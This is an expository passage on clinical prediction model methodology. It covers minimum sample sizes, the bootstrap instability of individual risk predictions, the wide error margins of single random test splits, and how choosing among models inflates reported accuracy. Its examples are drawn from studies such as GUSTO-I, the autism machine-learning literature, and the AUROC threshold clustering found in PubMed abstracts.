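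*Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary artery disease, shows the correct way to calculate sample size. Its researchers counted all 32 candidate coefficients before selecting any, and calculated that they needed at least 1,756 patients and 183 events. They had 2,067 patients and 215 events.

### How far one patient's predicted risk can move

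The shrinkage factor describes overfitting on average, but a doctor uses a model on one patient at a time. If the same team had sampled a different 200 patients, it would have built a different model, and that model might have predicted a very different risk for the same patient, a problem statisticians call instability.

Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, propose measuring it with the bootstrap:

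1. Fit the model to the original *n* patients and record each patient's predicted risk.
2. Draw *n* patients at random from the same dataset, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the entire model-building procedure on this new sample, including any tuning and selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
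5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

The researchers then plot each patient's original predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the predictions from the refitted models on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal. A tall column of points means the patient's predicted risk depends heavily on which patients the team happened to include.

Riley and Collins applied this method to data from GUSTO-I, a trial in 40,830 patients with heart attacks, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They used seven real predictors, such as age and previous heart attack, and in some models added 20 predictors that were random noise. The last column of the table gives the average distance between a patient's original risk and the risks from the refitted models.

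| Model | Patients (deaths) | Candidate predictors | Average shift, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 (2,851) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression | 300 (21) | 7 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with lasso | 752 (53) | 7 | 1.9 |
| Random forest | 752 (53) | 7 | 4.4 |
| Logistic regression | 752 (53) | 27, of which 20 noise | 3.8 |
| Logistic regression with lasso | 752 (53) | 27, of which 20 noise | 2.9 |

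The sample of 300 patients has three events per coefficient, the same ratio as the surgical study. Only 7% of these patients died, so most predicted risks were low and could not change much, which kept the average shift to 3.2 points. But for a patient with an original predicted risk of 50%, the refitted models gave risks from 10% to 80%.

The 752 patients are the minimum that Riley and colleagues' criteria require for seven predictors, but individual risks were still unstable at that size. With the lasso, patients with an original risk of 40% had a 95% range of about 20% to 60% across the refitted models. The random forest was worse, and a patient at 10% could receive any risk from 0% to 50%. The lasso model's AUROC only varied between about 0.74 and 0.79. An overall score can therefore be stable even when the risks of individual patients change greatly.

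Whether instability matters for a decision depends on the threshold. If doctors act on any risk above 5%, they will act whether a patient's predicted risk is 20% or 60%. If they act only above 50%, the threshold used in the surgical study's accuracy calculation, the patient's treatment may depend on which patients were used to train the model.

### Effective sample size for one prediction

A range of risks is hard to explain to a patient. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert it into a number of people. If *r* is the patient's predicted risk, then

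effective sample size = *r*(1 − *r*) / variance of *r* across refitted models

The numerator, *r*(1 − *r*), is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with risk *r*. The effective sample size is the number of patients with identical predictor values whose observed event rate would be as precise as the prediction. A predicted risk of 20% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points has an effective sample size of 0.16/0.0016 = 100. For the GUSTO-I patient whose 50% predicted risk could move between 10% and 80%, the effective sample size is about eight, if that range covers 95% of the refitted models.

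Thomassen and colleagues fitted five types of model to the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I and tested them on the 17,796 patients from other countries. All five had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83, but their effective sample sizes were very different:

| Model | Median effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 353 |
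| Neural network | 193 |
| Random forest | 4 |

Individual patients also differed greatly. For logistic regression, the lowest effective sample size was 12, despite a development dataset of 23,034.

The measure assumes that the model is correct, so these figures need cautious interpretation. Logistic regression can use information from all patients because it fits one simple formula to them. If that formula is wrong, its predictions may be precise but biased. The forest also ran on default settings. Still, the comparison shows that an AUROC gives very little information about how firmly the data support any one prediction.

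### Flexible methods and the samples that studies use

The minimum sample size formulas are for regression. Flexible methods generally need more data because they allow for many interactions between predictors and many ways of dividing up each one, which leaves far more to estimate from the same data. Riley, Ensor and colleagues warn, based on simulations by van der Ploeg and colleagues, that machine learning could need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression to keep overfitting small.

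Even in a smaller dataset, a flexible model can rank patients about as well as logistic regression, as the random forests in those simulations did on new outcomes. The case for much larger samples is strongest when doctors will rely on each patient's estimated risk. For such uses, the minimum sample size for regression is best treated as a lower bound.

Many studies fall below even this lower bound. Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, reviewed 36 cancer studies from December 2022 that developed machine-learning models. Only one gave a reason for its sample size. The median study had 426 patients available but trained its model on 310, after steps such as removing incomplete records and setting patients aside for testing. The 17 studies that reported how many events they used for training had a median of 87.

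Tsegaye and colleagues could calculate the regression minimum for 17 studies. The median requirement was 1,981 patients and 342 events. Five studies met all the criteria they applied, three had enough patients only to estimate the overall event rate, and nine met none of the criteria. (The median of 310 patients covers all 36 studies, so one should not simply subtract it from 1,981. The median shortfall within the 17 studies was 302 events.)

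The true shortfall is probably larger. The reviewers had to work out the expected R² from each study's own reported AUROC, and an inflated AUROC makes the required sample look smaller. When they instead assumed an R² of 15% of its maximum, only three of the 17 studies had enough patients.

### When there are not enough patients

A researcher who studies a rare disease could fairly reply that 1,700 patients may not exist. Waiting for that many would leave doctors without a model, still estimating risks from even less evidence.

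A small dataset can be worth using, but not for fitting 20 coefficients. With 200 patients, an R² of 0.1 and a shrinkage factor of 0.9, the formula allows about two coefficients. Stronger predictors, with an R² of 0.3, would allow eight. The team has to choose the predictors from earlier research or clinical knowledge, because choosing them by their association with the outcome in the same 200 patients would bring back the overfitting. It can also combine related measurements into a few summary scores without using the outcomes.

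Cutting the number of predictors can greatly reduce the largest of the sample size requirements. Riley, Ensor and colleagues calculate that developing a new model for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, requires 5,249 women if the model has 30 candidate coefficients and about 3,500 if it has 20. Cutting predictors doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to estimate the overall event rate, and 200 are too few for that in the surgical example.

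If a model already exists for a similar group of patients, updating it takes less data than developing a new one. The team might re-estimate only the intercept, to match the local event rate, or also multiply all the existing coefficients by a single new number. The second option requires estimating only one more number than the first, however many predictors the original model has.

Penalised methods such as ridge regression and the lasso also help, but least reliably in small datasets. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, simulated development datasets with exactly the recommended minimum number of patients. They tested each model on the rest of a simulated population of one million and measured its calibration slope, which is below 1 when predicted risks are too extreme and above 1 when they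 are too close to the average.

In a scenario with ten real predictors and a 20% event rate, ordinary logistic regression had a median calibration slope of 0.87, with 95% of slopes between 0.68 and 1.12. The lasso's median was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1, but its slopes ranged from 0.77 to 1.42. It corrected the overfitting on average but sometimes shrank the coefficients far too much. Across the scenarios, slopes from the lasso and ridge regression were typically as far from 1 as those from ordinary regression, or slightly further. A single shrinkage factor estimated with the bootstrap was more consistent.

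The chosen penalty also tends to be too small when a model needs a lot of shrinkage, because a model that fits its training data very well by chance appears to need little. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend using penalties in addition to an adequate sample, and advise researchers to report how much the penalty varies across bootstrap samples.

Researchers who are still recruiting patients can use the results so far to decide when to stop. In *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development* (2025), Legha, Ensor and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care from six measurements. They simulated recruitment by drawing patients from an existing database in random order. After every 100 patients, they refitted the model and used the bootstrap to estimate its calibration slope and the stability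 of its predictions. They stopped only when the model had met a target at two checks in a row.

The planned minimum of 342 patients assumed an AUROC of 0.78, based on an earlier study. But with 300 patients the corrected calibration slope was only 0.78, and reaching the target of 0.9 took 1,100. The planned minimum was too low because the predictors were weaker than expected, with an AUROC of 0.67 in the full database. With that value, the original formula would have given 994 patients. Stable estimates of individual risk required even more. Ordinary logistic regression needed 1,500 patients for the average 95% interval to be no more than 10 percentage points wide, and 1,800 to meet a further limit on how much individual risks could vary.

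A sequential rule can also save effort. If Legha and colleagues had expected an AUROC of 0.60, they would have planned for 2,931 patients, but they could have stopped at 1,100 if they only wanted to limit overfitting. For a rare disease, a team may run out of patients before it meets any target. The team could then see from the repeated checks how unstable the model still is, and would have a reason to pool its data with data from other hospitals before offering the model to doctors.

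## One random split: an honest estimate with a wide margin of error

Suppose the surgical team randomly sets aside 40 of its 200 patients, makes every modelling choice using the other 160, and tests the finished model once on the 40. The model gets 36 right, an accuracy of 90%.

It is tempting to argue that this figure must overstate the model's performance:

1. The test set is small.
2. The score from a small test set depends heavily on which patients happened to land in it.
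3. The reported score is therefore too high.

The accuracy from one random split of a small dataset can vary a lot and still be right on average, because chance can fill the test set with hard patients as well as easy ones. This variation makes reported accuracy too high only if somebody prefers high scores. For example, a team might split the data again after a disappointing result, or a journal might turn down models with an accuracy of 80%.

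### Why an untouched test set is fair

Let *a* be the true accuracy of the model fitted to the 160 patients, and *m* the number of test patients. The split was random and the team made no use of the test patients beforehand, so the model has a probability *a* of being right about each of them. Then

expected test accuracy = *a*

standard deviation of test accuracy = √( *a*(1 − *a*)/*m* )

The score contains no optimism, because the test patients' outcomes had no influence on the fitting.

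Many teams refit the model to all 200 patients before they publish it. The test score is then slightly pessimistic, because the published model was fitted to 40 more patients than the tested model. For a linear regression with 20 coefficients, the earlier formula for new patients gives an expected squared error of 1.14σ² when the model is fitted to 160 patients and 1.11σ² when it is fitted to 200, a difference of about 3%.

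The difference can be larger when data are very scarce. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated data with 500 predictors, only four of which mattered, and fitted a lasso. With 50 cases, the error estimate from a split averaged 3.08, while models fitted to all 50 had an average error of 2.37. With 100 cases, the figures were 1.63 and 1.54. On a real dataset, where the task was to tell corn fields from oat fields, the gap was negligible even with 50 cases (error rates of 10.8% and 10.6%).

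A team can avoid the pessimism by keeping the model it fitted to the 160 patients. As *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) explains, the estimate is then unbiased, but the model is worse than one fitted to all the data.

Collins and colleagues drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and predicted death with a logistic regression that had four real predictors and ten of pure noise. Fitted to the whole trial, the model had an AUROC of 0.815. When they split samples of 200 into 140 patients for fitting and 60 for testing, the test AUROC varied widely and was lower than 0.815 on average. The lower average was fair, because a model with ten useless predictors performs worse when fitted to 140 patients than when fitted to 20,207.

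### How fair tests add up to inflated results

Suppose many teams each build a model with a true accuracy of 85%, and each tests it fairly on 40 patients. By chance, 26% of the teams will get at least 36 predictions right. If only those teams publish, the average published accuracy will be 92%, although every team analysed its data correctly.

The biostatistician Steyerberg gives a possible example from breast cancer in *Validation in prediction research*. The first publication on MammaPrint, a 70-gene test, used data from 78 women for development and 19 for validation, and reported a relative risk of 18 for the high-risk group. A later study of 295 women found 5.1, and a trial with 6,693 women found 2.4. Steyerberg calls the early findings gross exaggerations. But the later studies enrolled different women, so a change of setting could explain part of the fall.

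A single team can produce the same inflation without any selection by journals. Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, writes that it is not uncommon for disappointed researchers to ask for a "re-do" with a new split, and that they sometimes fail to mention that the published result was their third attempt. The reported score has then been selected from several, so the formula for an untouched test set no longer applies.

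### How wide the margin is

With a true accuracy of 90% and 40 test patients, the standard deviation of the test accuracy is 4.7 percentage points. The usual interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 81% to 99%. But this method works badly for small test sets and high accuracies. If the model had got all 40 patients right, the interval would have had no width, even though 40 correct predictions can't prove that the model never makes mistakes.

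Bates and colleagues measured how often such intervals miss the true error rate. In the task with corn and oats, 90% intervals from a single split should have missed it 10% of the time, but they missed it 35% of the time with 50 cases and 19% with 100.

The Wilson interval is a better choice. It contains every true accuracy that would make the observed result unsurprising. If *p* is the observed accuracy and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

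[ *p* + *z*²/2*m* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*m*)

For 36 correct out of 40, the 95% interval runs from 77% to 96%, so the model could be wrong about anywhere from one patient in 25 to almost one in four. The lower limit is not far above 70%, the accuracy of predicting "no complication" for everybody.

To plan a test set, researchers can turn the simpler textbook formula around. For a margin of *d* either way,

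*m* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

At an accuracy of 90%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 138 test patients, and a margin of 2 points requires about 864. If the test set is a fifth of the data, the whole dataset needs about 690 patients for the 5-point margin and 4,320 for the 2-point margin.

These intervals cover only the chance variation in the test set. They treat the fitted model as fixed, so they don't reflect how the model might have differed with another 160 training patients. They also apply to future patients only if those patients come from the same population.

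### Why the number of events matters more

Accuracy uses all 40 test patients, but sensitivity uses only the 12 who had a complication. Suppose the model flags 10 of those 12 and does not flag 26 of the other 28, for 36 correct predictions. Its sensitivity is 83%, with a Wilson interval from 55% to 95%. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points requires 246 patients with complications. That means 820 test patients if the complication rate is 30%, or 2,460 if it is 10%.

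The AUROC also depends heavily on the smaller group. It compares every patient who had the event with every patient who did not, which gives 12 × 28 = 336 pairs in the surgical test set. Each patient with the event appears in 28 of those pairs, so if one such patient moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC falls by 1/12, or 0.083.

Steyerberg simulated 100,000 validations for each of several test set sizes, with an event rate of 30%. The table shows the range that contained 95% of the estimated AUROCs.

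| Test patients (events) | True AUROC 0.70 | True AUROC 0.80 | True AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (3) | 0.29–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 | 0.62–1.00 |
| 333 (100) | 0.64–0.76 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.86–0.93 |
| 1,667 (500) | 0.67–0.73 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.88–0.92 |

Even with 100 events, an AUROC of 0.80 is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events, so with the surgical study's 12 events it is nearly three times as wide, at about 0.15.

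The smallest test set in the simulation copies a real leukaemia study, in which a model perfectly separated three patients who relapsed from seven who did not. In the simulation, a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 separated the two groups perfectly in 15% of such tests, and one with 0.70 did so in 6%. Steyerberg describes validation on this scale as "merely window-dressing" and recommends at least 100 events, preferably more.

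A random split can also leave the test set with unusually few events. Without stratification, the surgical test set would contain between about 7 and 17 events in 95% of splits. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, construct an example with 18 test patients, about three of whom are expected to have the event. Over 20 random splits, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%. A lucky split might put only one event in the test set, and the model could then classify 17 of the 18 patients correctly with hardly any evidence about its sensitivity. Researchers can prevent this by stratifying the split so that both parts have the same share of events. Stratifying doesn't increase the total number of events, though, so estimates from a small test set remain imprecise.

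### The same data under different seeds

A random split depends on the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Changing the seed changes which patients are in the test set. The choice of seed is arbitrary, and a paper that uses one split reports the result for only one seed.

Kucukakcali, Akbulut and Sarici (2026), in *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, measured how much the seed matters in a dataset slightly smaller than the surgical one. Their data covered 165 patients with liver cancer, 63 of whom died within a year. They made a stratified 80/20 split, which left 33 patients for testing, and repeated the whole analysis, including tuning and the choice of threshold, with five more seeds. The table gives the test AUROCs of three methods based on decision trees.

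| Seed | Random forest | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (the original split) | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.892 |
| 7 | 0.777 | 0.804 | 0.765 |
| 19 | 0.788 | 0.658 | 0.738 |
| 63 | 0.731 | 0.746 | 0.673 |
| 88 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.819 |
| 123 | 0.735 | 0.719 | 0.677 |
| Mean | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.761 |

CatBoost's AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.892, and its balanced accuracy from 60% to 88%. The best method also changed from seed to seed. All three methods scored highest on the original split, which suggests that those 33 patients were easy to classify. If the team had stopped there, it could legitimately have reported an AUROC of 0.892. Readers would have had some warning from a confidence interval. The random forest's interval ran from 0.776 to 0.979, which barely includes the average over the six splits.

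A single random split does not always overstate a model's performance. In *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*, Hamou, Kernbach and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would need another operation for bleeding around the brain. They set aside 142 of their 564 patients for testing. Their best model had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.713 on the training patients and 0.688 on the test set. Even with that many test patients, the 95% interval for the test AUROC was wide, from 0.590 to 0.772.

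Results become erratic when there are very few events. *Causality-Guided Machine Learning for Retinoblastoma Survival Prediction* used ten random seeds to re-run an earlier model for a rare childhood eye cancer, with between 5 and 13 events in each validation set. The C-index, a version of the AUROC for survival times, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. One run with eight events produced an AUROC of 1.003, which is impossible and probably came from numerical instability.

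The spread narrows as the dataset grows. In *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, An, Park and colleagues (2021) made 1,000 random 70/30 splits of scan measurements from 258 patients with brain tumours. The test AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.045, which rose to 0.073 when they kept half of the patients. In a study of acute kidney injury, *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, the standard deviation was 0.014 over 50 repetitions with 10,000 patients each.

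An and colleagues' results also show why a single split is a poor way to diagnose overfitting. In one split of the 258 patients, the model's cross-validated AUROC within the training part was 0.882, but its test AUROC was 0.667. In another split, the figures were 0.709 and 0.911. *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, which used data from 700 patients with an early form of breast cancer, also found that higher training performance went with lower test performance for logistic regression. One likely reason is that both parts come from a fixed pool of patients, so if most of the patients who are easy to classify land in the training part, more of the hard ones are left for the test.

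Averaging over many seeds gives a steadier figure than one split, but it adds no new patients. If the 165 people in the liver cancer dataset happen to be easier to classify than most, the average will be too high however many seeds the team tries.

### The dispute over splitting

Steyerberg wants researchers to stop using random splits to validate prediction models, and Collins and colleagues and Harrell broadly agree. They argue that splitting a small dataset takes patients away from a model that already had too few, and still leaves too few to test it. They consider splitting unnecessary in a very large dataset (Steyerberg's example is more than 100,000 events with fewer than 100 predictors), because a regression model's apparent performance is already close to its true performance. For datasets in between, they recommend cross-validation or the bootstrap, which use every patient for both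 fitting and testing.

Harrell adds that when a team sensibly refits its model to all the data, the refitted model has not been validated. This is true, but the test score usually underestimates that model's performance only slightly. Cross-validation has the same limitation, because it also tests models other than the final one.

Those who defend a held-out test set care more about preventing mistakes and the temptation to use test data during development than about using data efficiently. Baygin and colleagues call a simple split "entirely defensible" if the test set has enough cases and nobody touches it during development. They add that more elaborate methods gain little when the team has fixed its model in advance and has a large test set. Resampling requires the team to repeat every modelling step correctly in each round, and an error there can inflate the result without anyone noticing.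 If the test set stays locked, the team can try anything on the training data and still get a fair final score.

Flexible methods such as nearest-neighbour rules and random forests also need to be tested on held-out data, even when the dataset is large, because their scores on the training data can still be too high. If a model takes days to train, repeating the training hundreds of times may be impractical. Collins and colleagues accept a split in that case, provided both parts are very large.

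Whether to split the data therefore depends on the number of patients and events. The surgical model, with 20 coefficients, needed at least 1,698 patients. To have that many left after an 80/20 split, the team would need about 2,120 in total. The test set would then contain about 425 patients and 127 events, which meets Steyerberg's minimum and gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for an accuracy of 90%. Below that size, a split leaves too few patients to fit the model. With only 200 patients, the critics of splitting are clearly right, and the team should fit its model to all 200 and estimate the optimism by resampling.

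With several thousand patients, either a single split or resampling is reasonable. Resampling is still more precise, but a split weakens the model only slightly and is easier for outsiders to check. Harrell is stricter and considers splits unstable below about 20,000 patients, or fewer if the predictors are strong. Above that size, a locked test set is an easy safeguard, and it may be the only practical one for flexible models that are slow to train.

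Harrell concedes one advantage of splitting: another researcher can hold the test set, so the developers cannot ask for a second split or adjust the model after seeing its score. This protects against selecting a favourable result, but it does not reduce the error due to chance. If the outside researcher holds only 40 patients and the model gets 36 right, the 95% confidence interval still runs from 77% to 96%.

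## Selection: choosing the model by the score that is then reported

Suppose the surgical team fits ten models to its 160 training patients and scores all ten on the other 40. Each score is a fair estimate of that model's accuracy, because no test patient influenced the fitting. The team keeps the model with the highest score and publishes that score. On average, the published score is too high, even though every calculation was correct. Ten models is realistic, since the 152 studies that Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed averaged more than nine models each.

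### The best of ten equal models

A single model with a true accuracy of 80% has a 7.6% chance of getting at least 36 of 40 test patients right. If ten such models make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.076)¹⁰ = 55%

and the expected best score is 89.2%. The surgical team's 90% could easily come from ten models that are each wrong about one patient in five.

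For *k* models with the same true accuracy *a*, tested on the same *m* patients, a good approximation is

expected best score ≈ *a* + *c* × √(1 − ρ) × √( *a*(1 − *a*)/*m* )

Here *c* is the expected largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. ρ is the correlation between the models' scores, which is 0 when they make their mistakes independently.

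In practice ρ is well above 0, because models fitted to the same patients tend to fail on the same hard cases. If the test set happens to contain few hard cases, all ten scores rise together, so the team gains from choosing the highest score only through luck that differs between models. With a correlation of 0.5, one of any two models is right and the other wrong for about 6 of the 40 patients, and the expected best score falls to 87%. With a correlation of 0.9, they differ on only about one patient, and the expected best score is 83%.

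A larger test set also reduces this overstatement. With 400 test patients and independent mistakes, the best of ten models scores about 3 points too high, compared with about 9 points for 40 patients.

Choosing a model by its score is still sensible when the models really differ. Suppose ten models have true accuracies that vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and their test scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The model with the highest score then has an expected score of about 91% and an expected true accuracy of about 82%. Choosing it gains about two points of true accuracy, but reporting its winning score overstates its accuracy by about nine.

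### Other choices that the score can guide

Besides choosing the type of model, a team can use the test score for less visible decisions, such as the settings, the predictors, the random seed, the cut-off for a positive prediction and which patients to exclude.

Choosing the cut-off on a small test set can by itself raise the reported score a lot. A model that ranks patients at random has a true balanced accuracy of 50% at every cut-off. If the surgical team tries every possible cut-off for such a model on its 40 test patients, 12 of whom had a complication, and reports the best result, the reported balanced accuracy will be about 60% on average. A favourable random seed can also raise the score considerably, as in the liver cancer data of Kucukakcali and colleagues.

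Choosing the measure after seeing the results can also overstate performance. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a 2026 review of models for appendicitis in children, warns that researchers can emphasise whichever metric or data split looks best. For example, they might report accuracy if it is high and switch to AUROC otherwise.

Researchers can do this without intending to mislead. The essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* describes how researchers with high expectations treat a poor score as a sign that they made a mistake, and adjust the model. When the score is good, they tend to believe it and stop. A team that works this way keeps searching until it gets a good result by chance, and it may not count the abandoned attempts as models.

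### High accuracy in small autism studies

If selection were common, small studies would report higher accuracies than large ones, because accuracy varies more by chance in small samples and picking the highest score therefore inflates it more. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, looked for this pattern in autism research. They searched the literature up to April 2019 and found 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish two groups, mostly autistic and non-autistic people, and reported accuracy. The median study had 80 participants.

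Reported accuracy fell as sample size rose. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, which accounts for 49% of the variance in accuracy. This is unexpected, because a model trained on more people should do better or at least no worse. The correlation was −0.64 among the 41 brain imaging studies alone, so the type of data does not explain the pattern.

Because a correlation across published studies can't show what caused it, Vabalas and colleagues ran simulations to test whether common validation methods alone could produce the same pattern.

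### Five ways of validating a model on pure noise

Vabalas and colleagues generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases, split equally into two groups, with 50 predictors made of random numbers, so every model had a true accuracy of 50%. They reduced the predictors to a smaller set, tuned the model's settings and estimated its accuracy, repeating this 50 times at each sample size. They tested a flexible method (a support vector machine) and a simpler one (logistic regression on the ten predictors that differed most between the groups).

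The five validation schemes differed in which data the researchers used for each choice:

| Scheme | Predictors chosen on | Settings tuned on | Estimated accuracy (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train/test split | Training data only | Training data only | About 50% at all sample sizes |
| Nested cross-validation | Training part of each round | Training part of each round | About 50% at all sample sizes |
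| Only the predictor choice nested | Training part of each round | All data | Support vector machine: significantly above 50% at 56% of sample sizes. Logistic regression: at 2% |
| Only the tuning nested | All data | Training part of each round | Significantly above 50% at every sample size, for both methods |
| Ordinary cross-validation after all choices | All data | All data | Far above 50% in small samples, and still above it with 1,000 cases |

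Nested cross-validation makes every choice again in each round, using only the patients not held out for testing. In the last scheme, the researchers chose the predictors and settings using all the patients, then cross-validated the resulting model. The patients held out of the fitting in each round had therefore already influenced those choices.

The same thing happened when the data contained a real signal. Vabalas and colleagues shifted ten of the 50 predictors by half a standard deviation in one group. With a split or nested cross-validation, the accuracy of the support vector machine rose with the sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 cases, close to the 78.5% that the best possible rule would achieve on these data. Ordinary cross-validation, run after all the choices had been made, gave higher figures, and below 60 cases it often gave 100%.

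These simulations show that selection can make small studies look better than large ones, as they do in the autism literature, but not how much of the real correlation between sample size and accuracy is due to selection.

### Why choosing predictors did more harm than tuning

There are about ten billion ways to choose ten predictors out of 50, while the support vector machine had only 49 combinations of settings and the logistic regression had 20. A setting also affects the model indirectly, by controlling how closely it fits the data it receives, whereas a chosen predictor brings a specific chance pattern into the model, including the part found in the test patients.

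For a simple rule one can calculate roughly how large the effect is. Suppose there are *N* patients, half of them with the event, and every predictor is noise. The *t* statistic of a predictor is the difference between the two groups' means, measured in standard errors. For noise, *t*² averages about 1. If the team keeps only the *k* predictors with the largest differences, their average *t*² rises to some higher value *q*. A rule that weights each kept predictor by its difference between the groups then has a cross-validated accuracy of roughly

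Φ( √(*k*/*N*) × (*q* − 1)/√*q* )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping all the predictors leaves *q* at 1, and the formula gives Φ(0) = 50%, as it should. Keeping the best ten of 50 raises *q* to about 3.2. The accuracy is then about 73% with 40 patients, 65% with 100 and 55% with 1,000, although the predictors contain no information.

The bias grows with the number of candidates. In a teaching example with made-up counts, Baygin and colleagues describe 60 patients with 10,000 noise predictors and randomly assigned outcomes. Ranking the predictors on all 60 patients and then cross-validating the classifier gives 56 correct predictions, or 93.3%. Repeating the ranking inside each round of nested cross-validation gives 31, or 51.7%. A bias of this size is realistic, since the formula gives 91% for the best ten of 10,000 predictors, where *q* is about 12.7.

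An ordinary clinical table has far fewer columns than the gene-expression examples, so the effect is much smaller. If the surgical team chose the best five of its 20 candidate predictors using all 200 patients, and all 20 were noise, cross-validation would give a balanced accuracy of about 57%, which is still enough to make useless predictors look slightly useful.

Vabalas and colleagues point out that their models relied heavily on choosing predictors, and that tuning could contribute more to the bias in a study that does little or no such choosing. When they searched a larger grid of settings, the bias grew for the support vector machine but not for logistic regression.

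One illustration of the danger of tuning uses ten cases and two noise predictors. The careless procedure scored 81% on two validation cases, and the careful one scored 50%. But the careless model was also fitted to those two cases, so the 31-point gap includes the ordinary optimism of testing a model on its own training data. It is therefore a poor measure of the effect of tuning alone.

A team can check its procedure by shuffling the outcomes among the patients and rerunning the whole analysis, including the choice of predictors. Baygin and colleagues recommend this test because shuffling destroys any real relationship between predictors and outcomes. If balanced accuracy stays clearly above 50% over many shuffles, information from the test patients is probably reaching the model.

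### Using one test set fifty times

A separate test set does not prevent an inflated score if the team repeatedly uses it to choose a model. Baygin and colleagues construct a second example with 600 patients for development, 200 for testing and another 200 held back until the end. The team compares 50 versions of its model on the first test set, all with a true accuracy of about 86%. If their errors were independent, the expected best score would be 91.2%. In the example, the best version scores 92% on the first test set and 86% on the patients held back.

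An ordinary 95% confidence interval accounts for chance in one score, but not for the team picking the highest of 50. The interval around the selected model's 92% runs from 88.0% to 95.5%, which excludes the true accuracy of 86%. Real versions of a model would usually have correlated scores, so the inflation would be smaller than in this example.

Once a test result changes any later decision, the test patients become part of the development data, and a fair test then requires new patients.

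Readers usually cannot tell how often a team used its test set. A paper that describes one model and one test could be the result of one attempt or of fifty.

### AUROCs just above round numbers

Selection that is not visible in individual papers may still leave traces across the literature. Textbooks and papers often call an AUROC above 0.7 acceptable, above 0.8 excellent and above 0.9 outstanding. These thresholds have no scientific basis, but they give researchers something to aim for.

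In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (2023), White, Parsons and colleagues searched more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and extracted 306,888 AUROC values from 96,986 of them. They excluded confidence limits, counted the values in each interval of 0.01, and compared the counts with a smooth curve. If nobody aimed for a threshold, the counts should rise and fall smoothly.

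AUROC values were clearly more common than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and less common than expected just below. The researchers had removed values given to only one decimal place, so rounding to 0.8 does not explain the jumps. The pattern remained when they used only the highest AUROC in each abstract.

They suggest many ways a team could get a model's score over a threshold. It could try hundreds of subsets of predictors, search for the best random seed, change how it fills in missing data, or remove patients who are difficult to fit. Some of these practices are acceptable with proper validation, provided the team reports how many models it tried.

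White and colleagues found the same kind of excess above an AUROC of 0.8 when they looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that does not select papers for their impact or novelty. This suggests that the excess comes from researchers rather than from editors rejecting models that score 0.79. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers may decide not to write up a model they consider too weak for any journal.

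The clustering of AUROCs just above thresholds such as 0.80 is good evidence that selection happens, but it doesn't reliably show how much selection inflates the typical result. A team that raises its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.81 through selection adds to the cluster, though it overstates the model's performance only slightly. A team that raises its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.86 overstates performance much more, but this may not show up in the clustering because 0.86 is not near a threshold.

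Meta-analyses look for selective publication by plotting each study's result against its precision. If weak results from small studies are missing, the plot is lopsided. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a 2026 review of models for a facial pain disorder, found a strongly lopsided plot for AUROCs that ranged from 0.726 to 0.991, and reported this as a sign of publication bias. But the test is not very reliable here, because the standard error of an AUROC shrinks as the AUROC approaches 1, which can make the plot lopsided even if every study is published. The AUROCs also came from training data, so they overstate how well the models would perform on new patients.

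### Separating overfitting from publication bias

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, try to estimate how accurate the models in a field really are from its inflated results. They assume that a team with *n* patients obtains the accuracy

observed accuracy = *A* + *a n*ᵇ + *z*/√*n* + chance

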